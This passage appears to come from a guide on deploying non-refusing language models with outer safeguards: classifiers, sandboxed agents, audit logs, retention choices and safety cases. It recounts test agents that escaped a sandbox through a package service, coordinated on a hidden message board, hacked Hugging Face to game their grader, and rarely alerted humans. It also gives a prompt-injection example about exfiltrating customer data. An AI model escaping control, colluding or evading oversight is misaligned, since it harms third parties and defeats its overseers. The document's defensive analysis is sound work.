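Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and argues for keeping harmful tools and data out of the agent's reach. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against its newest models with the classifier running. But the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the models already resisted nearly all attempts on their own. In the same tests, an OpenAI model's rate fell from 19.03% to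 5.83% with a comparable reviewer. A deployer whose model lacks strong training against planted instructions should expect a result closer to the OpenAI model's, or worse.

Yan's experiment had a more encouraging result for human approval. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Those who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the excess actions, compared with about 54% for the automatic reviewer and 40% for the people who set rules.

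The rules did badly mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. An organisation should therefore have its policy owner decide what is forbidden, instead of leaving each user to decide when a prompt appears.

The difference between the two experiments is probably partly due to the prompts. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as payments and messages, while a programmer may see hundreds of cryptic commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts didn't explain what the command would do.

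Approving a whole plan may work better than approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users surely reject plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because of a safety concern, but the higher rate still suggests that people read plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones, forbidding some altogether and making mistakes easy to undo.

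### The agent with a shell

An agent with a shell and credentials needs most of these limits at once. Suppose it runs on a non-refusing model and maintains a company's web servers. It reads support tickets, edits configuration files, restarts services and queries the customer database.

| Part of the job | Limit |
|---|---|
| Running commands | The whole agent runs in a disposable sandbox without administrator rights |
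| Using the database | A one-hour credential opens a test copy with invented customers |
| Using the network | The firewall permits the ticket system and two internal servers |
| Restarting services | A separate tool accepts three named services, five times an hour in total |
| Changing live settings | An engineer approves a written plan, and a separate tool applies exactly that plan within the hour |
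| Renting cloud machines | The cloud account has a fixed daily cap |

If an attacker submits a ticket telling the agent to upload the customer table to an outside server, the model may well try. Even if nobody recognises the ticket as an attack, the firewall blocks the upload and the table contains no real customer data.

The ticket system has to stay on the permitted list, though, and customers can read the replies. If the agent can see passwords or internal notes, it could put them in a reply, so the gate has to filter outgoing replies as well as commands.

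A planted instruction could also ask for something the agent is allowed to do, such as restarting the checkout service. Progent excludes such attacks from its scope because least-privilege rules cannot block an action that the job requires. The hourly limit allows at most five restarts an hour, but each one interrupts customers, so the company may want to lower the limit or require approval for the checkout service alone.

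If the agent ran 300 commands a day and asked about each one, the engineer would soon stop reading the prompts. With these limits, she might see four plans a day. She will still miss some bad ones, so the tool that applies a plan should save the old settings first.

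## Logs, review and response

The engineer who approves plans for the web-server agent will miss some bad ones, and a filter will miss some harmful requests. The deployer finds out about these mistakes only if it keeps logs and somebody reads them.

With an ordinary model, reviewers can use refusals as hints that somebody asked for something they shouldn't have. Elastic, a security software company, published a detection rule that searches a day's answers for the phrase "I cannot provide any information about" and lists every user who received it at least three times. Tenable (2026) sells a similar feature as an early warning of prompt injection and insider threats.

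Refusals are an unreliable signal of attack even with ordinary models. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tried eight attacks based on real agent incidents on 15 models, and refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among those that completed the tests. A non-refusing model produces almost no such signal, so Elastic's rule would return an empty list, which a busy security team could easily mistake for a sign that no attacks had occurred.

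By counting the policy gate's refusals and the requests that scored just below the classifier's threshold, a deployer can recover some of the information that a model's own refusals would have provided. But when a harmful request gets past the gate, the model answers it, and the log may hold the only evidence of it.

### What a record should contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version was running, which prompt template it used and who approved the release. In many companies that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. The problem is worse with a steerable model, because a strange answer may come from a line somebody added to the system prompt that morning.

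In one possible record for the parcel-scam email from the earlier examples, the classifier scored the request at 0.62, below this service's threshold of 0.70.

```
record         48213
time           2026-12-04 14:32:08 UTC
user           u-7731          project: public-chat
session        s-90412, message 3
model          hermes-4-14b, weights hash 9f2c...
system prompt  version 22
policy         public-chat, version 14, enforced
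classifier     version 6, running normally
prompt         encrypted, hash 41be...   fraud score 0.62
answer         encrypted, hash c07a...   fraud score 0.64
tool calls     none
decision       allow
reason code    DEFAULT
previous hash  77d1...
this hash      e3a8...
```

The record shows that the gate worked as configured and still let a scam email through. Without the scores, nobody could tell whether the classifier had rated the email just below the blocking threshold or far below it, and those faults need different fixes.

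The weights hash is a short fingerprint of the model file. The log needs it because somebody could replace the file with an altered copy and keep a name like "hermes-4-14b". The word "enforced" shows that the gate acted on this decision rather than only logging it in shadow mode. Recording whether the classifier was running helps reviewers find requests that passed while it was down.

Version numbers are useful only if the deployer keeps the old versions. According to *Policy Gateway Security & Privacy*, Abliteration's gateway keeps 50 policy revisions by default and then deletes the oldest. A team that edits its policy every day would lose each revision after about seven weeks.

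Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to include human decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a control for a limited time, with the person's name and reasons. An auditor can then check whether system prompt version 22 was approved before it went live.

Some actions may never reach the gateway's log. In Kodathala's tests with two agent harnesses, the model sometimes had the harness's own shell and file tools as well as the ones behind the gateway. It carried out the sensitive action with the harness's tools without contacting the gateway, so the gateway would not have logged it. The deployer should disable such duplicate tools and compare the gateway's log with one from the operating system.

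### Making later changes visible

An insider who helped a fraudster might want to change "allow" to "refuse" in record 48213. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any text into a short string. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each record's hash covers the record itself and the hash before it:

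h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The chain begins with a fixed starting value. If the insider edits record 48213, its contents no longer match its stored hash. If the insider also replaces that hash, the stored hash of record 48214 no longer matches, because it depends on the hash of record 48213. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch, as the small open-source library from Ojewale and colleagues does.

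An insider who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by editing a record and recalculating every hash from there onward, which takes a computer very little time. The new chain is consistent, so exposing the change requires a copy of the latest hash, saved before the edit, that the insider couldn't alter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about companies, noting that outsiders must still trust a company that runs its own append-only log.

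The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. It could use a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time and learns nothing about the records. If the operator later rewrote March's log, it couldn't get a new timestamp dated March. But an operator that planned ahead could get timestamps for two versions of the log and later produce the cleaner one. Sending each hash to a named outsider, such as the auditor, prevents this.

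The interval determines how much history an insider could rewrite unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes such a log for robots controlled by language models. It suggests signing or sending the hash after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment, and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. A chat service with five million requests a year handles about 570 an hour, so if it sent the hash hourly, an insider could change up to about 570 records unnoticed.

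A hash chain can't show that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it, so if the gateway logs the wrong user, the chain preserves that error.

### Alerts, samples and outside audits

Automated alerts detect patterns that someone defined in advance, such as ten gate refusals for one account in an hour or a sudden jump in usage at night. They are fast and cover all the traffic, but they miss whatever the filters they rely on miss. An alert based on fraud scores, for example, would not have flagged record 48213.

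Reviewers find what the alerts miss by reading sessions chosen at random. If a share *p* of sessions involves misuse and reviewers read *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Sessions read | Misuse in 1 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the misuse rate when reviewers find nothing. If 300 random sessions are clean, the deployer can be 95% confident that misuse affects no more than about 1% of sessions, which could still be 50,000 sessions out of five million. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean sessions, or 2,500 hours of review at five minutes each.

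These figures assume that reviewers recognise every case. If they catch only 70%, the limit after 300 clean sessions rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Slipping a few known cases into the sample is a good way to measure the reviewers' catch rate.

Reviewers can improve their chances of finding misuse by choosing some sessions deliberately. Suppose a service has a million sessions with 100 cases of misuse, and 80 of those cases are among the 10,000 sessions that scored just below the classifier's threshold. A reviewer who reads 300 sessions picked at random from the full million has a 3% chance of finding a case, compared with 91% if the 300 are picked at random from those 10,000. The deployer should still review some sessions picked at random from the full million, because the sessions just below the threshold won't include kinds of harm the classifier doesn't recognise and can't be used to estimate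 how common misuse is overall.

A reviewer who reads one session may see nothing wrong with it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request in case one succeeds. Reviewers should therefore see an account's recent history alongside the sampled session.

An independent audit checks the people who run alerts and reviews, so the auditor shouldn't report to them. The auditor can compare the log with the hashes kept outside it and check that each policy change was approved. To test for missing records, the auditor can send harmless requests from ordinary-looking accounts and look for them in the log later.

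*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a similar surprise check to verify which model a hosted service runs. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to use. The auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer, and identifies itself only after receiving the answers. It then demands proof that the claimed model produced those answers. This could help a deployer that rents a non-refusing model, since the deployer can't inspect the host's weights file.

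### Stored prompts as a danger to users

This review requires the deployer to store users' prompts, which may attract thieves. In September 2024, a hacker stole the database of Muah.AI, a site offering "uncensored" AI companions. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* reports that 1.9 million email addresses were exposed alongside image prompts. The prompts were often highly sexual, and many described the exploitation of children. In 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, the hacker said the site seemed poorly built and that finding vulnerabilities hadn't taken long. Many of the email addresses appeared to be personal accounts under real names.

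Similar leaks have followed. A breach of My Lovely AI in April 2026 exposed the data of more than 100,000 users, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. A breach of Cuties AI exposed prompts and 144,000 email addresses (Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach*).

The Muah.AI leak supports both sides of the argument about logs. It exposed adults with lawful fantasies to blackmail, but it provided evidence of people trying to produce child abuse material. If the site had kept no prompts, those adults would have been safe, and outsiders would probably never have learned about the attempts to produce abuse material.

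Much of the damage came from storing prompts next to email addresses. UpGuard's *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* describes a leak of equally intimate prompts, some involving the sexual abuse of children, but without usernames. Researchers found about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a free program for open-weight models, and 117 were leaking prompts. A deployer can get some of the same protection by logging only a random number for each user and keeping the list matching numbers to names in a separate database with separate access.

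### What zero retention removes

Some hosts of non-refusing models avoid the danger of storing prompts by not keeping them. In *Zero Retention*, Abliteration promises that it processes prompts and answers in memory and never writes them to disk. It does keep token counts, timestamps, error codes and billing data. Customers of its Policy Gateway can also have records of each decision, including the reason code, the categories triggered and the model.

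Those records can show that the gateway refused a request and which user sent it, but they are nearly useless for finding the filter's mistakes. An "allow" entry looks the same whether the user asked for a poem or a scam email, so reviewers can't sample the traffic for misuse or measure how much the filter misses.

*LLM guardrails with audit logs and rollouts*, another of the company's pages, advertises logs that make every decision "explainable". Its sample record gives the policy, the project and the code REWRITE, but not the original message, so a reviewer couldn't judge whether the gateway should have rewritten it. The demonstration on the company's home page shows each prompt next to the decision, but the stored log apparently wouldn't include the prompt.

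The customer can fill the gap by logging prompts on its own server before sending them to Abliteration, and logging the answers that come back. It should also export the records of the gateway's decisions to its own storage, because Abliteration now keeps them only briefly.

Venice, the company that commissioned a Dolphin model, likewise doesn't log prompts or answers in normal use. Venice's *Privacy* lists what it may keep, including account identifiers, IP addresses, timestamps and the chosen model. These records are enough to identify a person and show when they used the service. In Venice's strictest mode, the user's software encrypts the prompt, and only a sealed part of the server's hardware can decrypt it, so Venice couldn't filter the prompt on its way there. Venice also switches off features that need readable text in this mode, such as web search and memory.

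Under OpenAI's rules for hosted models, customers with zero retention are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires (OpenAI). Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them.

### Keeping evidence without leaving it open

The providers of the strongest hosted models have recently moved away from discarding every exchange. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and immediately deleting it isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. It also says that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

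In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers that previously had zero retention. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for a reason such as an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Under its general business terms, Anthropic keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

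OpenAI took a different approach in August, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the content or holds the encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of a problem, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer uses its own records to investigate.

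Anthropic then announced an option in which monitoring data stays in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's reviewers. Some banks and law firms had said that only their own staff were cleared to read the material. Until that option is ready, eligible organisations can use the generally available models with zero retention for internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

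| Approach | Example | What reviewers can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Muah.AI, which stored prompts with email addresses | Any stored session | A breach exposes everyone |
| Metadata only | Abliteration, Venice | Who used the service, when and how much | Missed requests stay invisible |
| Encrypted logs opened on cause | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, where the customer investigates | Sessions that an automated check flags | No random sample unless the rules allow one |
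| Short retention | Anthropic's 30 days | Recent sessions | A late complaint may find nothing left |

A combination makes the most sense for the public chat service, which could encrypt prompts and answers and delete them after 30 days, but keep flagged sessions and metadata for longer. Its rules should let reviewers read a few hundred random sessions a month with names removed, because otherwise they would see only sessions the classifier had already flagged. The service should tell users about this. A high-risk system in the EU would also have to meet the legal minimum for keeping logs.

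The internal log-analysis tool can keep fuller records because its users are a few employees who know about the monitoring. But its prompts may contain passwords from the original logs, so the record should point to those logs instead of copying them. The manager who wanted to monitor his staff shouldn't be a reviewer.

Deleting a record would normally break the hash chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the content and, when someone requests deletion, erases the encrypted text but keeps the row. The chain remains valid as long as each record's hash covers a fingerprint of the encrypted text rather than the text itself.

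### When someone finds misuse

Before launch, the deployer should write down who gets each kind of alert and what that person may do without asking anyone. This plan would suit a company that runs both a chat service and an agent:

| Event | Who gets the alert | First action | Who else to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several fraud flags on one account | Reviewer, the same day | Read the account's history | The user, if suspended |
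| Sign of suicide risk | Reviewer on duty, at once | Check that the crisis reply went out | Emergency services, if danger seems imminent |
| Sexual material involving children | Safety lead, at once | Suspend the account and lock down the evidence | The authority named by law |
| Theft of stored prompts | Security lead, at once | Cut off the intruder's access | Data protection authority, affected users |
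| Agent exceeds its limits | Engineer on call, at once | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Owner of any system it touched |

Each of these roles needs someone on call at all hours who has the authority to shut the service down alone. Otherwise the response may come late, as it did when OpenAI's test model broke into Hugging Face. Restarting the service, like loosening a rule, should require two people.

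An engineer who stops an agent also has to cancel its queued jobs and any scripts it started, because these could keep running without it. If the agent runs on a disposable machine, the engineer should copy the disk as evidence before the system deletes it.

A person should confirm a serious flag before the deployer tells the police. When a kind of harm is rare, most flags for it are wrong, and a mistaken report could send officers to the home of a novelist. Gizmodo describes human review of this kind at OpenAI, where automated systems flag conversations about harming others and reviewers can refer imminent threats to law enforcement.

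OpenAI notes that the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the EU, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority, generally within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Suppose a reviewer finds record 48213 in the monthly sample. She saves the prompt and answer, which the system would otherwise delete after 30 days, and reads the account's other sessions. They contain 40 versions of the same email, so she suspends the account and revokes its keys.

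The team then fixes the filter by sending borderline messages to a second classifier that has a written definition of fraud. Lowering the threshold instead would also block the bank's higher-scoring warning about parcel scams. The change becomes version 15 of the policy after two people approve it.

The team can then run version 15 over the past month's roughly 410,000 requests to look for other fraudsters, which is possible only because the service stored the prompts. Even a full recheck with a small guard classifier would cost less than $2 at the batch price quoted earlier, about $4 per million prompts.

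The incident gets its own entry in the audit log. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what remains to be done. In this case, one remaining task is to find out whether any of the 40 emails reached a victim.

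## How well outer safeguards replace refusals

Suppose the public chat service receives 100 harmful requests a day and its filter catches 95% of them, so five reach the model. An ordinary model that refused 90% of those five would give one harmful answer every two days on average, while a non-refusing model would usually give five a day. To do as well without refusals, the filter would need to catch 99.5% of harmful requests.

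This assumes that the model is as likely to refuse a request the filter missed as one it caught. When layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is the product of the layers' miss rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Here that is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one attack in 200. But if the model would have answered every request the filter missed, the deployer loses no protection by doing without refusals.

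| Share of the filter's misses that the model would refuse | Harmful answers a day with refusals | Recall the filter needs without them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 60% | 2 | 98% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 96.5% |
| 0% | 5 | 95% |

### Whether filters and refusals miss the same requests

Separately built systems tend to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson, who found this in programs that different people had written to do the same job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which 12 language models attempted 224 programming problems, and different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

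Programming errors are only indirect evidence about filters and refusals. Still, a guard classifier and a model that refuses are both language models trained on similar examples of harm, so a request disguised as fiction may well get past both.

Refusals seem to contribute little against people who try hard. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's classifiers raised the share of attempts refused from 14% to more than 95%. If the model's refusals and the classifiers failed independently, the classifiers alone would have stopped about 94%, so the refusals would have added only about one percentage point. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, so against someone using them, its refusals would reduce the five missed requests to 3.2 at best.

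Refusals probably matter more when someone asks openly for a kind of help that the deployer forgot to forbid. For example, the chat service's policy has no rule that covers a user asking how to track an ex-partner's phone without her knowledge. An ordinary model might refuse anyway, but a non-refusing one will probably explain how to do it. The filter's recall won't reveal this gap if the testers measured recall only on the harms in the policy. The deployer could recover some of the lost protection by running a general classifier with broad categories and sending its flags to reviewers.

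A layer's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites a set of hand-written rules that missed 52.9% of cases in an outside test. If rules like these caught half of the five requests that the chat filter missed, they would halve the number of harmful answers, while a second classifier with 95% recall would add nothing if it missed the same five. It still makes sense to use several imperfect layers because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues, no single technique is safe enough alone.

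### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym without several of its usual safeguards. In this benchmark, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that both models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they also lacked the production system prompts and the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions.

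The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that had it. They found flaws in the service and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to trick the program they thought would grade their work.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
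| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and investigated |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests |
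| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Continued attacking OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the break-in to its agents |

OpenAI therefore had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. The staff who investigated that alert had already linked the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the improvised message board. Yet the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company should have responded sooner to some early signals. Another alert would have achieved little unless it reached someone prepared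 to stop the test.

Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI quotes a few agents that declined to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

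The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They warn that the model made mistakes and might have misled them, since it was one of the models involved in the attack. They did not check OpenAI's account of what its missing safeguards would have done, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

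### What the missing safeguards might have prevented

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when OpenAI used its production harness and system prompt instead of the lighter prompts it uses for research tests. It tested the harness and prompt together, so the result doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. OpenAI gives no absolute rates and doesn't name the model. It had shut down the main research model by 25 July, so it may have tested a different one. Its documents are also inconsistent about whether the harness came from ChatGPT or from Codex, its coding agent.

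Even a hundredfold reduction, from 700 attackers to seven, might not have prevented the break-in, because METR traced both the stolen Hugging Face credentials and the first way of reading files from its servers to a single agent. However, seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share, so the attack might have shrunk more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident. The reviewer is a separate model that checks tool calls needing extra permissions before they run. In each record OpenAI tested, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI doesn't report how many records it used or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. Replaying records also can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, and these agents rarely gave up.

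A reviewer that blocks most dangerous actions can still fail if the agent is allowed to keep trying. Suppose an attack takes five dangerous actions and the reviewer blocks 80% of attempts at each one. If the first block ends the run, the agent has a 0.2⁵ chance of completing all five, or about 0.03%. If it can retry, it needs five tries per action on average, so it finishes after about 25 tries. A deployer should therefore stop an agent after a small number of serious blocks and have a person review what it did.

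OpenAI's third test concerned chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads an agent's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. Someone also has to act on the page, and under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Any deployer could easily adopt that rule.

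The production filters would probably also have prevented the incident, because OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But the purpose of the test was to write exploits, so the filters would have blocked the legitimate work too. A security team doing similar work has to rely more on isolation and on checking the agent's actions.

### Why the incident doesn't isolate refusals

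OpenAI never repeated the test with normal refusals restored and everything else unchanged, so nobody knows how much difference refusals would have made. A model that refused to write exploits would have stopped at the start, but one that accepted the task could still have gone on to attack Hugging Face without any user asking it to.

Unsolved tasks and the research model's training also contributed. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around its restrictions. METR understands that neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to answer every request. The agents therefore probably kept some reluctance to do harm, which might explain why a few declined. A non-refusing model might have less reluctance,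 but the incident provides no evidence either way.

The effect of a system prompt depends on how well the model has learned to follow it. OpenAI trains its own models and designs the harness they run in, and models varied widely in the HiddenLayer tests of conflicting instructions. Someone deploying Dolphin or Hermes therefore shouldn't expect OpenAI's hundredfold improvement. They can measure the effect by giving their agent an impossible task in a sealed test environment, with and without the prompt.

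Both models were closed and probably more capable attackers than most models a company would run on its own servers, but OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. OpenAI later reported that its models had also gone online during cyber tests run by two outside partners, again with reduced safeguards.

In this incident, the sandbox and the ban on direct internet access looked like separate protections, but the agents got around the ban through a package service that many of them shared. OpenAI is now adding network controls at two separate levels, so that a fault in one shouldn't open the other. Anyone planning a deployment should look for any single fault that would disable two safeguards at once. For example, if the prompt filter and the answer filter run on the same server, a crash there would disable both.

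### Testing the assembled deployment

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process for companies that develop advanced models, and deployers can use it too:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence that they work, together and separately.
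4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The institute also recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence. This matters for a small deployer, whose engineers may otherwise be assessing their own work.

The test needs to include the model that the service will run. If testers put an ordinary model behind a filter and count refusals, they may credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. The title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) refers to how much of the refusals credited to a guardrail it can account for. Two of the guards the paper examined accept only text, so they could not block anything because of the images in the test. A buyer should ask which model the vendor used when testing the filter.

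The requests used to test a filter should come from the deployer's own threat model, because a filter's score can change a lot with the type of attack. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of instructions planted to mislead an agent.

Suppose the chat service's testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a private copy of the service, switching its filters on and off. These figures are invented:

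| Filters running | Harmful answers that reach the user |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| Prompt filter only | 90 |
| Answer filter only | 72 |
| Both | 36 |

The prompt filter misses 10% of the 900 and the answer filter misses 8%. If they failed independently, only about seven harmful answers would get past both. The real number is five times that, because the answer filter catches 92% of harmful answers overall but only 60% of those that the prompt filter lets through. Testing each filter separately would not have shown this drop.

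The testers can then replace the non-refusing model with a related model that does refuse, such as Qwen3 14B in place of Hermes 4 14B, and leave both filters on. If 20 harmful answers per 1,000 requests now reach the user instead of 36, the outer safeguards still have to close a gap of 16. The team should also run harmless requests through each version, since the team could easily close the gap with filters that block far too much.

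To be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 99.5% of harmful requests, testers would need to send about 600 representative ones without a failure. Even then, the result covers only requests like those tested. Red-teamers also need time to change their approach after each block, as a real attacker would.

For an agent, the testers could plant an instruction to upload a file of invented customers, then switch off the action reviewer and check whether the firewall still blocks the upload. They should do this in an isolated copy of the system with dummy credentials. OpenAI's June alert is a good reason to test how staff respond, too. A manager could trigger a realistic alarm at night and time how long staff take to stop the agent.

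Operators need to retest after any change to the model, system prompt, policy, classifier or tools. Even switching the reasoning mode can change the results, as the RefusalBench scores showed. OpenAI also warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap in the safeguards. A practical schedule is to run a few hundred saved requests automatically after every change, and to repeat the full test before a major release and every few months. Some of the saved requests should be hidden from the people who tune the filters.

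### Making a safety case

A safety case brings these results together in an argument that others can check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument can be that the model is unable to cause the harm or that the safeguards prevent it. A deployer with a capable non-refusing model usually needs to argue that the safeguards prevent it.

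*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical company's assistant. The argument's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The threat is a novice with little relevant experience and a budget under $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

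The company first measures what a helpful-only version of its model could contribute. Red-teamers then try to get the same help from the protected version, and the company records how many requests the red-teamers fulfil over time. It grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only version's). The company doesn't ban testers' accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the company adds that time to the results.

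The next step is to estimate whether the extra effort would make people give up. If someone needs *r* answers and the unprotected model supplies *Q* a day, the protected model takes:

days needed = r/Q + E(r)

Here *E(r)* is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose a harmful plan needs 200 answers, an unprotected model supplies ten a day, anyone who gets all 200 has a 5% chance of success, and there are 50 attempts a year. These figures, like the others, are invented.

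| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 20 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Safeguards cost half a day per answer | 120 | 2% | 0.05 |
| No assistant | 150 | 1% | 0.025 |

The protected assistant adds 0.025 successes a year, or one every 40 years, compared with 0.725 a year for the unprotected one. The company would multiply the 0.025 by the harm from each success and compare the result with its threshold. For open weights, the "no assistant" row should include people who could run the same model themselves. Including them makes the deployer's contribution look smaller, so the deployer should record how it estimated how many there are.

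If somebody publishes a trick that defeats all the safeguards, the time needed falls back towards 20 days. The company therefore keeps testing after launch and promises to fix a growing risk, or restrict access, within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after such a trick appeared, which would leave enough time to respond. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily and call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

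The company described by Clymer and colleagues also relies on refusal training, along with identity checks, filters, bans, rewards for reporting weaknesses and daily fixes. Someone deploying a non-refusing model would have to show that the other safeguards are enough without refusal training. The deployed model would be close to the helpful-only model that Clymer and colleagues use as a baseline.

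The method suits harms that take weeks of questions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant damage. A fraudster may need only one good email, and an agent can delete a database with one command. A month is far too long to respond to either. The case for an agent should therefore rest mainly on what its credentials and network allow it to reach, while the chat service could use a much simpler version:

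| Claim | Evidence | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble what users ask for | A comparison with randomly sampled sessions | After adding a feature or attracting a new audience |
| No more than 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer | About 300 test requests with no failures, using the non-refusing model | After any change to the model, prompt, policy or filters |
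| Users can't bypass the gateway | Failed attempts to contact the model's server directly | After any network change |
| Staff can stop the service within 15 minutes | A drill at night without warning | Every three months, or when the on-call team changes |

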